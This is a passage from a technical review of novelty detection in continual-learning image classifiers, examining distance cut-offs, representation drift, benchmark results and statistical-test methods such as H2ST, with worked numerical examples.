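| MNIST, 5 | 84.9 | 92.8 | 96.8 | 90.8 |
| MNIST, 9 | 54.2 | 48.4 | 21.5 | 62.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5 | 79.5 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 9 | 28.7 | 24.8 | 0.1 | 50.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 55.0 | 30.2 | 54.9 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 | 12.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 60.4 |

With five known classes, fitting $\eta$ mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. With nine, it helped a lot, because the original rule had almost stopped flagging novel images on two of the datasets. But the resulting system was still useless on CIFAR-10, where it handled 5.3% of known images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine classes. Its accuracies on known and novel images averaged 33%, while flagging every image as novel would average 50%.

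The result also depends on which measure the search maximises. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures above come from maximising the geometric mean of the two accuracies, which penalises imbalance between them. When the search on MNIST maximised total accuracy instead, it chose an $\eta$ of 2.09 for five classes, compared with 1.56. Novel detection then fell to 81%, and total accuracy was 88.1%, lower than the 91.7% achieved with the original rule.

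Known classes can be good stand-ins for novel ones, but not always. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez also calculated the best $\eta$ by looking at the novel class in advance. It was 1.55 for five MNIST classes, almost identical to the fitted value, but 0.62 for five CIFAR-10 classes, where the fitted value was 0.17.

The study compares a fixed multiplier with a revised one on the same kind of features. Both versions fit a mean and standard deviation to each class and recompute them as the network changes, so the study does not compare a fixed boundary with an adaptive one. Recomputing them requires all the old training data, which most continual learners don't have. The initial search also takes a lot of computation because it trains a separate model for each class left out.

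### One learned distance limit or one per class

The Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm and its deep-network successor, DeepNNO, both used one distance threshold for all classes, but DeepNNO adjusted it during training. According to *Boosting Deep Open World Recognition by Clustering* (Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues, 2020), DeepNNO raises the threshold after correct predictions and lowers it after false positives and false negatives. This is odd because the two errors call for opposite corrections.

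Fontanel and colleagues instead learn a maximum distance for each class. They divide the replayed images into two parts, train the network and update the prototypes on one, and fit the limits on the other. A class's limit is meant to grow when one of its own held-out images lies outside it and shrink when an image from another class lies inside. (The printed formula has the signs reversed, but only this version fits the stated aim of reducing rejection errors.)

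Each error counts equally in adjusting the limit, so the limit settles where it excludes as many of the class's own images as it admits from other classes. Suppose a class's own images lie at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and images from other classes lie at 5, 7 and 8. Any limit between 5 and 7 excludes one of the class's own images and admits one from another class, so the limit settles in that range.

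They also compared separate limits with one shared limit in the same two-stage pipeline, which is the most direct test of the question among these studies. With separate limits, the system correctly rejected 65.2% of novel images but also wrongly rejected 27.4% of known ones, a gap of 37.8 percentage points. With one shared limit, the gap was 22.6 points. Some of this difference could come from where the cut-offs were set, because a shared limit that was too loose or too tight would also narrow the gap.

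### Choosing a cut-off without knowing the task

If each task has its own cut-off, the system must decide which one to apply. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Prompt Knowledge Transfer for Open-World Continual Learning*, introduce Pro-KT, an image classifier that steers a frozen network with small trained prompts. After each task $n$, it stores a threshold equal to the average score of the task's training images times a constant $r$:

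$$\mu^n = r \cdot \frac{1}{N_n}\sum_{i=1}^{N_n} s_i$$

The score $s_i$ comes from the classifier's outputs and is not a distance. The paper calls it softmax entropy, but entropy is normally high when a classifier is unsure, and Pro-KT treats inputs with low scores as novel. The largest raw class score would fit that rule better, and a later paper by some of the same researchers describes these thresholds as based on raw scores.

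Multiplying the mean score by a constant $r$ gives a cut-off that doesn't account for how widely the scores spread. Suppose two tasks both have a mean score of 10, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. With $r = 0.8$, both get a cut-off of 8. If the scores are normally distributed, this keeps 98% of the first task's inputs but only 75% of the second's.

Pro-KT uses a task's own threshold if someone supplies the task's identity at test time. Otherwise, it applies the newest threshold to every input. This shared threshold adapts whenever the system learns a new task, but it isn't fitted to the older tasks. Those tasks may already be at a disadvantage, since Udayangani and colleagues found that a continual learner wrongly flagged more known images from older tasks than from recent ones.

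On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, Pro-KT's AUROC was 92.7% with task identities and 91.0% without. On a sequence of five datasets, including birds, clothing and printed letters, it was 88.6% with task identities and 82.8% without. The drop was larger on the more varied sequence, as one would expect if the tasks needed different cut-offs.

These figures are hard to interpret, however. When Li and colleagues removed the boundary, AUROC fell to about 50%, even though an ordinary AUROC does not depend on a cut-off. They do not explain the drop. They also did not test one fixed threshold on Pro-KT's features, so the results do not show how much the stored thresholds contribute.

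Outside an experiment, inputs arrive without a task identity, and an input from an unseen task belongs to none of the learned tasks. Systems that compare distances usually check only the nearest prototype's cut-off or, like ADB, accept the input if it falls within any prototype's cut-off.

Tasks A and B from the earlier example, with cut-offs of 5 and 10, show how each rule can fail. If an image from B lies 7 from an A prototype and 8 from its own, the nearest-prototype rule wrongly flags it because 7 exceeds A's cut-off. The "any" rule accepts it because 8 is within B's cut-off. However, the "any" rule also wrongly accepts a mushroom at distances 7 and 9.5, which the nearest-prototype rule flags.

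### Heads that compete to accept an input

Jia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-driven OOD Detectors Are Class-Incremental Learners*, give every task its own adapter and classification head. Each head has one fixed direction, or anchor, per class, with equal angles between all anchors. Training pulls each image's features towards the anchor of its class, and the score is the cosine similarity between the features and the anchor.

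The paper describes each head as accepting inputs from its own task and rejecting all others, but the system has no cut-off for rejecting an input. It picks the class with the highest score across all heads, so it would assign an input from an unseen class to a learned one. The paper uses "OOD" (out-of-distribution) to mean classes from other learned tasks, and its main results measure accuracy only on learned classes.

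On that measure, the method did well when the classes were hard to tell apart. On photographs of 196 car models split into ten tasks, its average accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 73.1% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 92.9% and 92.0%. These comparisons cover whole systems, and none tests a fixed boundary against an adaptive one.

A smaller experiment tests more directly whether scores from different heads are comparable. Jia and colleagues trained ordinary linear heads, cosine heads and their fixed-anchor heads on two tasks, then subtracted the wrong task's highest score from the right task's highest score. The fixed anchors gave larger differences and far fewer cases in which the wrong task scored higher.

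The theory behind the anchors is weaker evidence because the theorem gives only an upper bound on how well a head's scores can separate its own task from the others. Spreading the classes apart raises that bound, which allows better separation but does not guarantee it.

Classifying images without task identities also takes more computing time, because each adapter produces different features for the same image. The system first scores every class with an averaged adapter, then processes the image again with the adapters for the tasks that contain the three highest-scoring classes. On a difficult set of photographs split into five tasks, the second step raised final accuracy from 59.8% to 64.0% and inference time from 3.8 to 9.2 seconds.

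### Fitting a boundary to five examples

*Improving Open-world Continual Learning under the Constraints of Scarce Labeled Data* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents OFCL, a framework that gets many examples of its first classes but only five of each later one. OFCL gives every class a centroid and a radius. It finds the centroid nearest to an input and checks whether the input falls within that class's radius, so it doesn't need to be told which task the input belongs to.

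The loss for a class with radius $r$ has three parts:

$$\lambda r^2 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big[1+\sum_{\text{own}} e^{\alpha(d-r)}\Big] + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big[1+\sum_{\text{other}} e^{-\beta(d-r-m)}\Big]$$

Here $d$ is an example's distance from the centroid. The first term shrinks the ball. The second expands it when the class's own examples lie outside, and the third shrinks it when examples of other classes come within a margin $m$ of its edge. Because of the exponentials, the examples that violate these conditions most have the most influence. With distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and a large $\alpha$, the example at 10 almost completely determines how strongly the second term expands the ball, whereas ADB's loss gives it no more weight than any other.

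The paper also gives a quantile rule that uses only examples of other classes. The radius is a low quantile of their distances from the centroid, minus the margin. If those distances are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, a 20% quantile and a margin of 0.5 give a radius of 4.5. The published algorithm applies this rule and then adjusts the radius by training.

Using other classes to set a class's radius makes sense when examples are scarce. In a task with ten classes of five images each, every class has five images of its own and 45 from other classes. But those 45 all come from the same task, so if cats arrive with dogs, the cat radius depends on where the dogs lie and not on where trucks from another task lie.

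Five examples are too few to locate the edge of a class. If they are a random sample, a boundary set at the largest of their distances covers 83% of the class on average and has only a 23% chance of covering at least 95%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 examples.

A second problem is that the centroid is computed from the same five training examples, so it lies closer to them than to new members of the class. With independent features, the average squared distance to the centroid is 0.8 times the class's total variance for the training examples and 1.2 times for new members, which puts new members about 22% farther away. In 768 dimensions, distances within a class would vary by only a few percent, so a ball that just enclosed the training examples would exclude nearly every new member. Real features are correlated, which makes the effect less predictable. With 500 training examples, new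 members would be only 0.2% farther away. Measuring distances on held-out images, as Fontanel and colleagues do, avoids this bias, but a class with five examples has few to hold out.

Li and colleagues tested OFCL on 200 bird species and on miniImageNet. Its AUROC was 69.7% on the birds and 76.2% on miniImageNet, compared with 61.3% and 59.6% for the best of eight other detectors. Its false positive rate was still about 70% on both, so it accepted most novel images.

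Some of the advantage comes from the trained vectors that OFCL adds to each image's representation. Removing them lowered AUROC to 67.1% on the birds and 70.6% on miniImageNet. To test the boundaries, the paper removes the whole component that holds them, which leaves the system with no detection at all. It does not replace the learned radii with one shared radius on the same features. Raising the quantile made detection worse with a margin of 0.5 but better with larger margins.

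A system can also collect more examples before it finalizes its model of a new task. *incDFM* builds a statistical model for each class or task and scores inputs by how badly the model reconstructs their features. When a new task appears, it first selects only the most clearly novel inputs, fits a model to them, and uses that model to select more. Starting with the clearest cases means fewer known inputs get into the new task's model by mistake.

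### One boundary over nine sessions

In *SphereVideo*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked a learned boundary over nine training sessions. Their system separates real videos from AI-generated ones and has a single boundary around the real videos, not one for each task. In each session, it trained on fake videos from another generator, more real videos and some replayed examples. It therefore had labelled examples from both sides of the boundary, which most novelty detectors lack.

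The system scales each feature vector to length 1 and measures its cosine similarity $s$ to a learned prototype of real videos. It accepts a video as real if $s$ exceeds a learned margin $m$. Over the nine sessions, $m$ fell from 0.497 to about 0.492, so the largest accepted angle from the prototype rose from 60.2 to 60.5 degrees. Li and colleagues call this a slight expansion and suggest that it was needed to include more varied real videos.

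The centre of the region may have moved more than its edge. The prototype's similarity to its original position stayed above 0.998, which still allows a shift of up to 3.6 degrees. Even with an unchanged margin, a shift in the centre would exclude some videos that were previously accepted, so the margin alone does not fully measure stability.

The margin changed more when the researchers removed the losses that keep real videos close together, so its stability depended partly on training the features to fit the boundary. Replacing an ordinary flat boundary with the spherical one raised average accuracy after the last session from 86.0% to 88.9%, and the full method reached 91.1%. Without replay, a version of the method reached 74.2%.

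Li and colleagues did not test a margin fixed at its initial value. The learned margin changed so little that a fixed one might have done about as well, provided that training still shaped the features around it.

A stable boundary also helps only if novel inputs fall outside it. The system caught 90.3% of fakes from eight commercial generators it had not trained on, and accepted 92.0% of real videos. The researchers then collected 400 videos from two newer generators, leaving out any with visible flaws in single frames. The system caught only 54.75% of these at first, and 93.75% after further training.

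## How further training shifts the stored distances

A prototype and its cut-off are computed from one version of the network. When the system later trains on vehicles, the weights change, and so do the feature vectors for photographs of cats. Researchers call this change in the features representation drift. Because the stored prototype and cut-off stay the same, photographs of cats can then fall outside the cat boundary, and photographs of mushrooms can fall inside it.

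Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, measure it by how far a class's true average moves when the network learns task $t$:

$$\delta_c^t = \lVert \mu_c^t - \mu_c^{t-1} \rVert$$

$\mu_c^t$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ under the network after task $t$. After further training, a system that has deleted its cat photographs still has the old average for cats but cannot compute the new one. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) describes how, as a side effect, nearest-prototype classification starts to favour the most recently learned classes.

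### A worked example

Suppose each image has a single feature, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around 0 for cats and around 5 for mushrooms. The system stores a cat prototype at 0 and a cut-off of 2. It then trains on vehicles, which happens to move the cat mean to 3 and the mushroom mean to 1.

| Situation | Cats accepted (%) | Mushrooms accepted (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
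| Before training on vehicles | 95 | 0.1 | over 99.9 |
| After, with the old prototype | 16 | 84 | 8 |
| After, with a recomputed prototype | 95 | 50 | 86 |

With the old prototype, the system rejects most cats and accepts most mushrooms. The AUROC of 8% means that a mushroom nearly always looks more familiar than a cat. Recomputing the prototype brings the cats back inside the boundary but still lets in half of the mushrooms. After further training, the mushrooms lie two standard deviations from the average cat instead of five, and changing the prototype or cut-off cannot restore that separation.

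Further training can therefore leave a stored description out of date, which a new measurement would fix. It can also bring known and novel inputs closer together, and only better features would fix that. If the cats and mushrooms had both moved by 3, moving the prototype by 3 would have restored the original performance. The cut-off can also go out of date. If the cats' standard deviation had doubled, the old cut-off would accept only 68% of them, even with a correct prototype.

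Classification accuracy can stay high despite this problem. If the system also has a truck prototype at 10, a cat at 3 is still closer to the cat prototype, so the system labels it correctly even though the cut-off of 2 rejects it.

### Known images that start to look novel

In *OpenCIL*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) combined four continual learners with 15 detectors and took the novel images from other datasets. As tasks accumulated, the learners often became less confident about images from old classes than about novel images. The detectors then flagged the old images as novel, while the learners assigned novel images to the newest classes with high confidence. AUROC fell quickly over the first few tasks and then levelled off, but classification accuracy kept falling.

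Learners that classified more accurately were not always better at detecting inputs from unseen tasks. On ImageNet, split into ten tasks of 100 classes each, the learner WA had a higher average accuracy than BiC (52.2% against 49.6%) but a lower average detection AUROC (67.0% against 69.4%).

Most of these detectors use only the classifier's outputs, so they have no stored distances to go out of date. Their decline shows that the networks themselves had become worse at separating old classes from novel inputs.

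### Fifteen learners and fourteen detectors

The largest comparison so far comes from Gupta and colleagues, who tested 210 combinations of 15 continual learners and 14 detectors. They also trained six of the learners with each of three methods meant to improve detection, then paired the results with the same detectors for another 252 combinations. All the systems used ResNet-32, a small network trained from scratch, on CIFAR-100 split into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. Learners with replay could keep 2,000 images.

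The table shows the AUROC for six learners when the score is the largest softmax probability. The first row is for a reference system that, at every step, trains on all the data seen so far. Accuracy is the average over the sequence of ten tasks.

| Learner | Accuracy, 10 tasks (%) | AUROC, 5 tasks (%) | AUROC, 10 tasks (%) | AUROC, 20 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data so far | 76.3 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
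| BiC | 62.0 | 68.0 | 64.7 | 62.7 |
| DynamicER | 59.6 | 63.9 | 58.3 | 54.0 |
| iCaRL | 57.7 | 67.7 | 62.8 | 56.1 |
| ER-ACE | 57.2 | 68.1 | 65.5 | 64.3 |
| Plain replay | 54.4 | 67.2 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| LwF | 45.6 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 56.7 |

Splitting the same classes into more tasks did not affect the reference system, but it lowered the AUROC of every continual learner. So the drop comes from learning the tasks one after another with little old data, not from the number of tasks. With 20 tasks, DynamicER, which adds network capacity for each task, did little better than guessing.

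Pairing the most accurate learner with the best detector did not necessarily give the best results. BiC was the most accurate of the six learners, but ER-ACE had a higher AUROC in all three settings, and plain replay matched BiC's AUROC on ten tasks even though its accuracy was almost 8 points lower. Gupta and colleagues conclude that designers have to test the learner and the detector together.

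The most reliable scores across learners were simple ones computed from the classifier's outputs, namely the largest softmax probability, the largest raw score, energy and entropy. Mahalanobis distance did much worse in almost every pairing, as did OpenMax, which models how far each class's outputs usually lie from their average.

This is partly because the researchers computed statistics for the new classes after each task and left those of earlier classes unchanged. By the tenth task, a Mahalanobis detector was comparing features from the current network with averages from up to nine earlier versions of it, as in the second row of the worked example.

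It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from old statistics, because the benchmark has no run that recomputes them on the same networks, although the learners with replay had images they could have used. Mahalanobis distance also did poorly on the reference system, whose features kept changing too. It did best with iCaRL, where its AUROC was 12% higher than on the reference system. iCaRL classifies images by their nearest prototype, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that such learners suit distance scores. They also cite good results for Mahalanobis distance with a learner that protects the weights each old task depends on, which keeps its features the same.

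The three training methods usually involved a trade-off between accuracy and detection, measured by AUROC. Outlier exposure trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of unrelated images. On ten tasks, it raised BiC's AUROC from 64.7% to 72.1% but lowered its accuracy from 62.0% to 55.9%, and it made iCaRL much worse on both measures. LogitNorm, which removes the overall size of the raw scores during training, raised BiC's AUROC by 2 points but lowered its accuracy by 24. By contrast, PixMix, which blends training images with pictures of fractals, improved both measures for five of the six learners and raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by 5 to 10%.

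### What a frozen pre-trained network changes

Results on large pre-trained networks look far better. Udayangani and colleagues froze such a network and trained only prompts and a classifier on top of it. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, an ordinary linear classifier, again using the largest softmax probability, had an AUROC of 89.3%, 24 points above the best learner in the table.

The protocols differ in which classes count as novel, and Udayangani and colleagues report the result at the end of the sequence rather than an average over it. The gap is also too large to be explained by drift alone. The reference system that trains on all the data forgets very little but still reached only 74.5%, so most of the difference probably comes from better features.

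However, further training can still change the parts above a frozen main network. Udayangani and colleagues tested one trained learner by treating each of its tasks in turn as the only known one. On ImageNet-R, the false positive rate was considerably higher when the known task was an older one than when it was recent.

### TA-KAN's narrower responses for earlier tasks

The proposed remedy, TA-KAN, uses a classifier based on the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which passes each feature through a learned curve instead of multiplying it by a single weight. The curve is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps at evenly spaced centres $c_i$. Training on an input mainly changes the bumps near that input's feature values, so a new task should disturb earlier ones less.

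TA-KAN gives each task $t$ its own bump width. For a feature value $z$, the response of a bump is

$$\phi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{(z-c_i)^2}{2(\alpha_t s)^2}\right), \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha_{\min} + \frac{t-1}{N-1}\,(1-\alpha_{\min})$$

where $s$ is the spacing between centres and $N$ the total number of tasks. With five tasks and $\alpha_{\min} = 0.5$, the width factors are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. A feature value one spacing from a centre gets a response of 0.61 with the widest bumps and 0.14 with the narrowest. A novel input that is slightly off from what is usual for an early task therefore gets a weaker response.

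The width of a task's bumps depends on its place in a sequence of known length. The first task has the narrowest bumps as soon as the system learns it, and they do not shrink further as later tasks are learned. Udayangani and colleagues suggest giving any tasks beyond the planned number a factor of 1.

At test time, the system has to infer which task's width to use. Each prompt has a key, a vector that training pulls towards the frozen network's features for the prompt's task. The system finds the key with the highest cosine similarity to the input and uses the width of that key's task, even when the input comes from an unseen task.

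The same similarity also adjusts the novelty score. If $S(x)$ is the largest softmax probability, $q(x)$ the frozen network's features and $k$ runs over all the keys, the adjusted score is

$$S_{\text{guided}}(x) = S(x)\cdot\frac{1+\max_k \cos(q(x),k)}{2}$$

If a cat and a mushroom both have a softmax probability of 0.8, but their best key similarities are 0.6 and 0.1, their adjusted scores are 0.64 and 0.44. The keys work as task-level prototypes, so the method needs no old images. Later training does not change the query because it comes from the frozen network without prompts.

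The table gives results on 200 bird species, measured at the end of the task sequence and averaged over splits into 5, 10 and 20 tasks.

| Classifier | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 68.7 | 78.8 | 68.0 |
| KAN | 63.5 | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| KAN, narrow bumps for every task | 60.1 | 82.3 | 76.1 |
| KAN, learned width for each task | 64.7 | 81.5 | 78.2 |
| KAN with key similarity | 58.5 | 82.8 | 78.4 |
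| TA-KAN | 58.0 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| TA-KAN with key similarity | 55.8 | 84.4 | 78.0 |

Narrowing every task's bumps reduced accuracy by about 2 points, while narrowing them mainly for early tasks barely reduced it and improved detection more. Learning the widths during training did not help. Udayangani and colleagues think the learned widths fitted the known tasks too closely.

The schedule helps mostly at the end of the sequence. Averaged over all stages, TA-KAN's FPR95 without key similarity was 55.2%, against 56.0% for the ordinary KAN. Gains were also smaller on ImageNet-R, where each class mixes styles such as cartoons, sketches and origami. With ten tasks, the full method lowered FPR95 from 43.0% to 40.0%, a drop about as large as the KAN's standard deviation between runs.

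The choice of score sometimes mattered more than the new classifier. On the bird dataset split into ten tasks, the full method with its default score had an AUROC of 82.0% and an FPR95 of 68.3%, while an ordinary KAN using its largest raw output as the score had an AUROC of 82.7% and an FPR95 of 57.0%. On ImageNet-R with five tasks, an ordinary KAN with the energy score had an AUROC of 87.5%, compared with 85.9% for the full method.

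Nearest-neighbour distance was a poor alternative to the key-based score. With a buffer of 1,000 stored images, its AUROC on the birds was 57%, compared with 86% for the key-based score. That buffer holds only about five images per species, so the result is better evidence of the effect of a small buffer than of drift.

TA-KAN stores no cut-off, and the experiments use only AUROC and FPR95, so they do not test a boundary set in advance.

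### Freezing the features or measuring them again

The surest way to keep stored distances valid is to stop changing the features. ContLoRA does this by computing its task descriptions on the frozen network without adapters. Systems with a separate adapter for each task can also keep each adapter's features fixed, but this takes extra computing time.

The accuracy lost by freezing the network depends on how good its features already are. In tests on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks and a network trained from scratch, two methods that freeze the network, FeTrIL and FeCAM, reached final accuracies of 35% and 32%. Xu and Krawczyk, who ran the tests, reached 51% with their own method, which keeps training the network.

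Freezing a strong pre-trained network does not always reduce accuracy. In *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared their method, which adds a LoRA adapter for every task, with RanPAC, which adapts the network only on the first task and then freezes it. RanPAC was about as accurate on CIFAR-100, scoring 92.1% to their method's 91.9%, but it was 4 points behind on ImageNet-R, whose images differ more from ordinary photographs.

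If the network keeps changing, a system with replay can run its stored images through the new network after each task and recompute the prototypes, covariances and cut-offs. Keeping the images takes storage and sometimes raises privacy concerns. The recomputed values are also less accurate, because 2,000 images spread over 100 classes leave 20 per class. An average of 20 random images typically misses the true class average by about 22% of the class's spread, so recomputing helps only if the features have moved by more than that. A cut-off fitted to these images may also be too tight, because the network has trained on them repeatedly.

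### Estimating where the old classes have moved

A system that has no old images can estimate the drift from the new task's images. It runs each image through the network before and after training on that task, and records how far the features moved. Yu and colleagues introduced this idea in 2020, and Wu and colleagues apply it to LoRA adapters on a frozen network.

Drift occurs in their system even though the main network never changes. It adds each new adapter's weights to those of all earlier adapters, so a cat photograph passes through the vehicle adapter too. To estimate how far the average of old class $c$ has moved, the system takes a weighted average of the movements of the new images:

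$$\hat\Delta_c = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(z_i^{\text{new}} - z_i^{\text{old}})}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i^{\text{old}}-\mu_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The estimated shift of the old class's prototype is a weighted average of how far the images moved, with the most weight on images that were close to the prototype before further training. Suppose three truck images lay at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the cat prototype and moved by 2, 1 and 0. With $\sigma = 1$, their weights are 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01, so the estimated shift is 1.8.

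In the worked example, the cats actually moved by 3. Moving the prototype to 1.8 would raise the share of cats accepted from 16% to 79%, still well short of 95%. It would also raise the share of mushrooms accepted from 84% to 88%, because their centre at 1 is 0.8 from the corrected prototype, compared with 1 from the old one. The estimate assumes that cats moved in the same way as the trucks that resembled them, and the system has no cat examples left to test this.

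Wu and colleagues handle covariances differently. They don't estimate how the stored covariances have changed but try to stop them from changing. For pairs of images from the same new class, an extra loss penalises any difference between their Mahalanobis distance under the old network and under the new one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cov}} = \sum_{i,j}\left|\,d_M(z_i^{\text{new}}, z_j^{\text{new}}) - d_M(z_i^{\text{old}}, z_j^{\text{old}})\,\right|$$

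Both distances use the new class's covariance under the old network. The loss preserves the shape of the distribution of truck features, which is meant to preserve the shape for cat features as well. The system also has to store a covariance for every class, which takes about 236 MB for 200 classes at 1.18 MB each.

After correcting the averages, the system draws artificial feature vectors from the stored class distributions and retrains the classifier on them. On ImageNet-R with ten tasks, correcting the averages raised final accuracy from 79.4% to 80.8%, and the covariance loss alone raised it to 80.7%. Using both raised it to 81.6%, and adding a loss that keeps some of the network's internal features stable raised it to 81.9%.

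Xu and Krawczyk replace the weighted average with a small network that learns from the new task's images to map old features to new ones. The network then updates every stored average and covariance. A second network is trained alongside it to map new features back to old ones, and a loss penalises both networks when a feature mapped in one direction and back differs from the original. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, final accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 46.8% for AdaGauss, the method they built on. The change added about 264,000 weights, or 2.4% of the main network's size.

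A linear map was 3.5 to 4.2 points less accurate. This suggests that different parts of the feature space move in different ways. However, the linear map also had fewer weights, and the researchers did not test one of equal size. The gains nearly vanished on bird photographs with a pre-trained network, where a low learning rate had kept the drift small.

Both studies tested only classification. Xu and Krawczyk prove that a small enough error in the moved statistics leaves the classifier's choice between two classes unchanged, but an error of the same size can still push a cat image across its class's cut-off. Their most useful evidence for detection is a separate measurement of how far the corrected prototypes lay from the true class averages. This distance was smaller than for two earlier methods, AdaGauss and LDC, but not zero.

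### When the inputs move and the classes stay the same

Distances also go out of date when the inputs change but the network doesn't, for example when a driving system trained in clear weather meets fog. *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for gradual changes in the inputs. The detector is trained to adapt to a series of shifted images so that a few updates will be enough later. In use, it keeps the main feature extractor fixed and updates only a small adapter and the classifier, using 100 unlabelled images at each step. It also recomputes the class averages and covariance, then generates artificial novel inputs near the edges of the classes to train against.

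The test used CIFAR-10 photographs with blur, fog and other corruptions of changing severity, with other corrupted photographs as the novel images. Without adaptation, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 46.9%, slightly worse than guessing. Updating the classifier on the shifted images raised this to 64.8%, and the full method reached 70.6%, although its FPR95 was still 86%.

On rotated digits, the new method mainly improved classification. Its network recognised 36% of the digits, compared with 26% for the network of an existing detector that did not adapt. Their detection AUROCs were almost the same, at 97.7% and 97.5% respectively.

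At every update, the method needs the original labelled training data, which a continual learner usually no longer has. The 100 new images must also come from known classes, so someone has to filter out novel inputs before the detector has adapted.

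## Statistical tests in place of a chosen distance threshold

In a statistical test, the designer chooses an error rate, often 5%, and the cut-off follows from it. The test flags an input only if the evidence would be that unlikely for an input from a learned task. A designer who instead sets the cut-off directly, for example at the mean plus two standard deviations, doesn't know how many errors it will cause.

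### How H2ST tests each learned task

*H2ST* (Liu, Zhao and Guo, 2025) uses a test that involves no distances. A small classifier is used to distinguish stored examples of a learned task from the inputs now arriving. If the stored examples are animals, the classifier can do no better than chance when the arriving images are also animals, but it should soon do better when they are mushrooms. *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2022) had already used such a test to detect when inputs stop following the training distribution. H2ST gives every learned task its own test.

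When an input arrives, the system goes through the tasks in the order it learned them:

1. It draws a random stored example of the task and computes the features of both images with the current network.
2. The task's classifier labels each image as stored or new, and then trains on the correct labels.
3. The system works out the classifier's accuracy over the last $w$ pairs, which is $2w$ predictions.
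4. If that accuracy is compatible with guessing, the system assigns the input to the task and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next task.

An input that every task rejects counts as novel. The current network processes both images, so the system has no stored averages that could go out of date, but it has to keep old images.

The Clopper–Pearson interval defines "compatible with guessing". For $k$ correct predictions out of $n$, it gives the range of true accuracies that fit the result at significance level $\alpha$:

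$$\left[\,Q\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,k,\,n-k+1\right),\;\; Q\!\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,k+1,\,n-k\right)\right]$$

Here $Q(p; a, b)$ is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has a share $p$ of its probability. With 20 predictions and a 5% significance level, 15 correct predictions give an interval from 50.9% to 91.3%. This excludes the 50% expected from guessing, so the task rejects the input. With 14 correct, the interval runs from 45.7% to 88.1%, which includes 50%, so the task accepts the input.

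Stopping at the first acceptance saves computation. If known inputs come equally often from $T$ tasks and every test is correct, a known input needs $(T+1)/2$ tests on average, or five for nine tasks, while a novel input still needs all nine. In a timing experiment with nine tasks, H2ST took 16.7 milliseconds per input, compared with 22.0 for a version that always runs every test.

### H2ST's results, and what accepting everything would score

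Liu and colleagues tested H2ST on seven image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-100 and two sets with ten tasks each, using two continual learners with replay. They compared it with six scores computed from the network's outputs or the size of its features, and with MORE, a continual learner that treats replayed images as novel examples during training. The table gives averages over the seven datasets for plain replay, one of the two learners. F1 is calculated with known inputs as the positive class.

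| Method | F1 (%) | Accuracy in identifying the task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest raw score (best F1 of the six scores) | 56.4 | 32.7 |
| MORE | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Every test run on every input | 75.4 | 84.1 |
| H2ST | 86.5 | 88.1 |

Early stopping saved time and raised F1. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher F1 to later classifiers having fewer tasks to tell apart, since they receive only inputs that were rejected at earlier tasks.

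For the methods that needed thresholds, the researchers used the true labels to search for the best values, an unusually favourable setup. Even so, many of these methods' scores are no better than those of a system with no detector. On the five-task datasets, each round after the first had 6,000 novel inputs and 4,000 known ones, and a system that accepted every input would get an average F1 of 52.86%. ODIN scored exactly that on miniImageNet with both learners.

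The balance between known and novel inputs matters a great deal, and Liu and colleagues varied it on two datasets. The last column, calculated from the numbers of inputs, gives the score a system would get if it accepted every input.

| Novel and known inputs per round | H2ST, CIFAR-10 (F1, %) | H2ST, CIFAR-100 (F1, %) | Accepting everything (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 8,000 | 83.3 | 52.9 | 86.7 |
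| 4,000 and 6,000 | 90.4 | 68.2 | 71.3 |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | 91.2 | 87.1 | 52.9 |
| 8,000 and 2,000 | 93.3 | 91.3 | 30.0 |

When four in five inputs were known, H2ST did worse than no detector on both datasets, at least by this measure. A deployed system may well face such a mix. Results improved as the share of novel inputs rose, which Liu and colleagues attribute to more varied data for the test classifiers and more training data for the main network once people have labelled the inputs.

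Each task supplied novel inputs in one round and known inputs in the next two, then dropped out, so the experiments provide little evidence about recognising tasks learned long ago. The comparison also doesn't show that H2ST would beat a well-fitted distance boundary, because none of the six scores measures distance to a stored class or task.

### Whether H2ST is "threshold-free"

H2ST, which Liu and colleagues call threshold-free, avoids a cut-off on distance, but a designer still has to choose the significance level and the window size, which together set a cut-off on the classifier's accuracy. At the 5% level, the cut-off is 75% for 20 predictions and about 53% for 1,000. With fewer than six predictions, even perfect accuracy isn't significant at that level, so the system could never flag anything. The paper lists both settings as inputs to the algorithm but doesn't give the values used.

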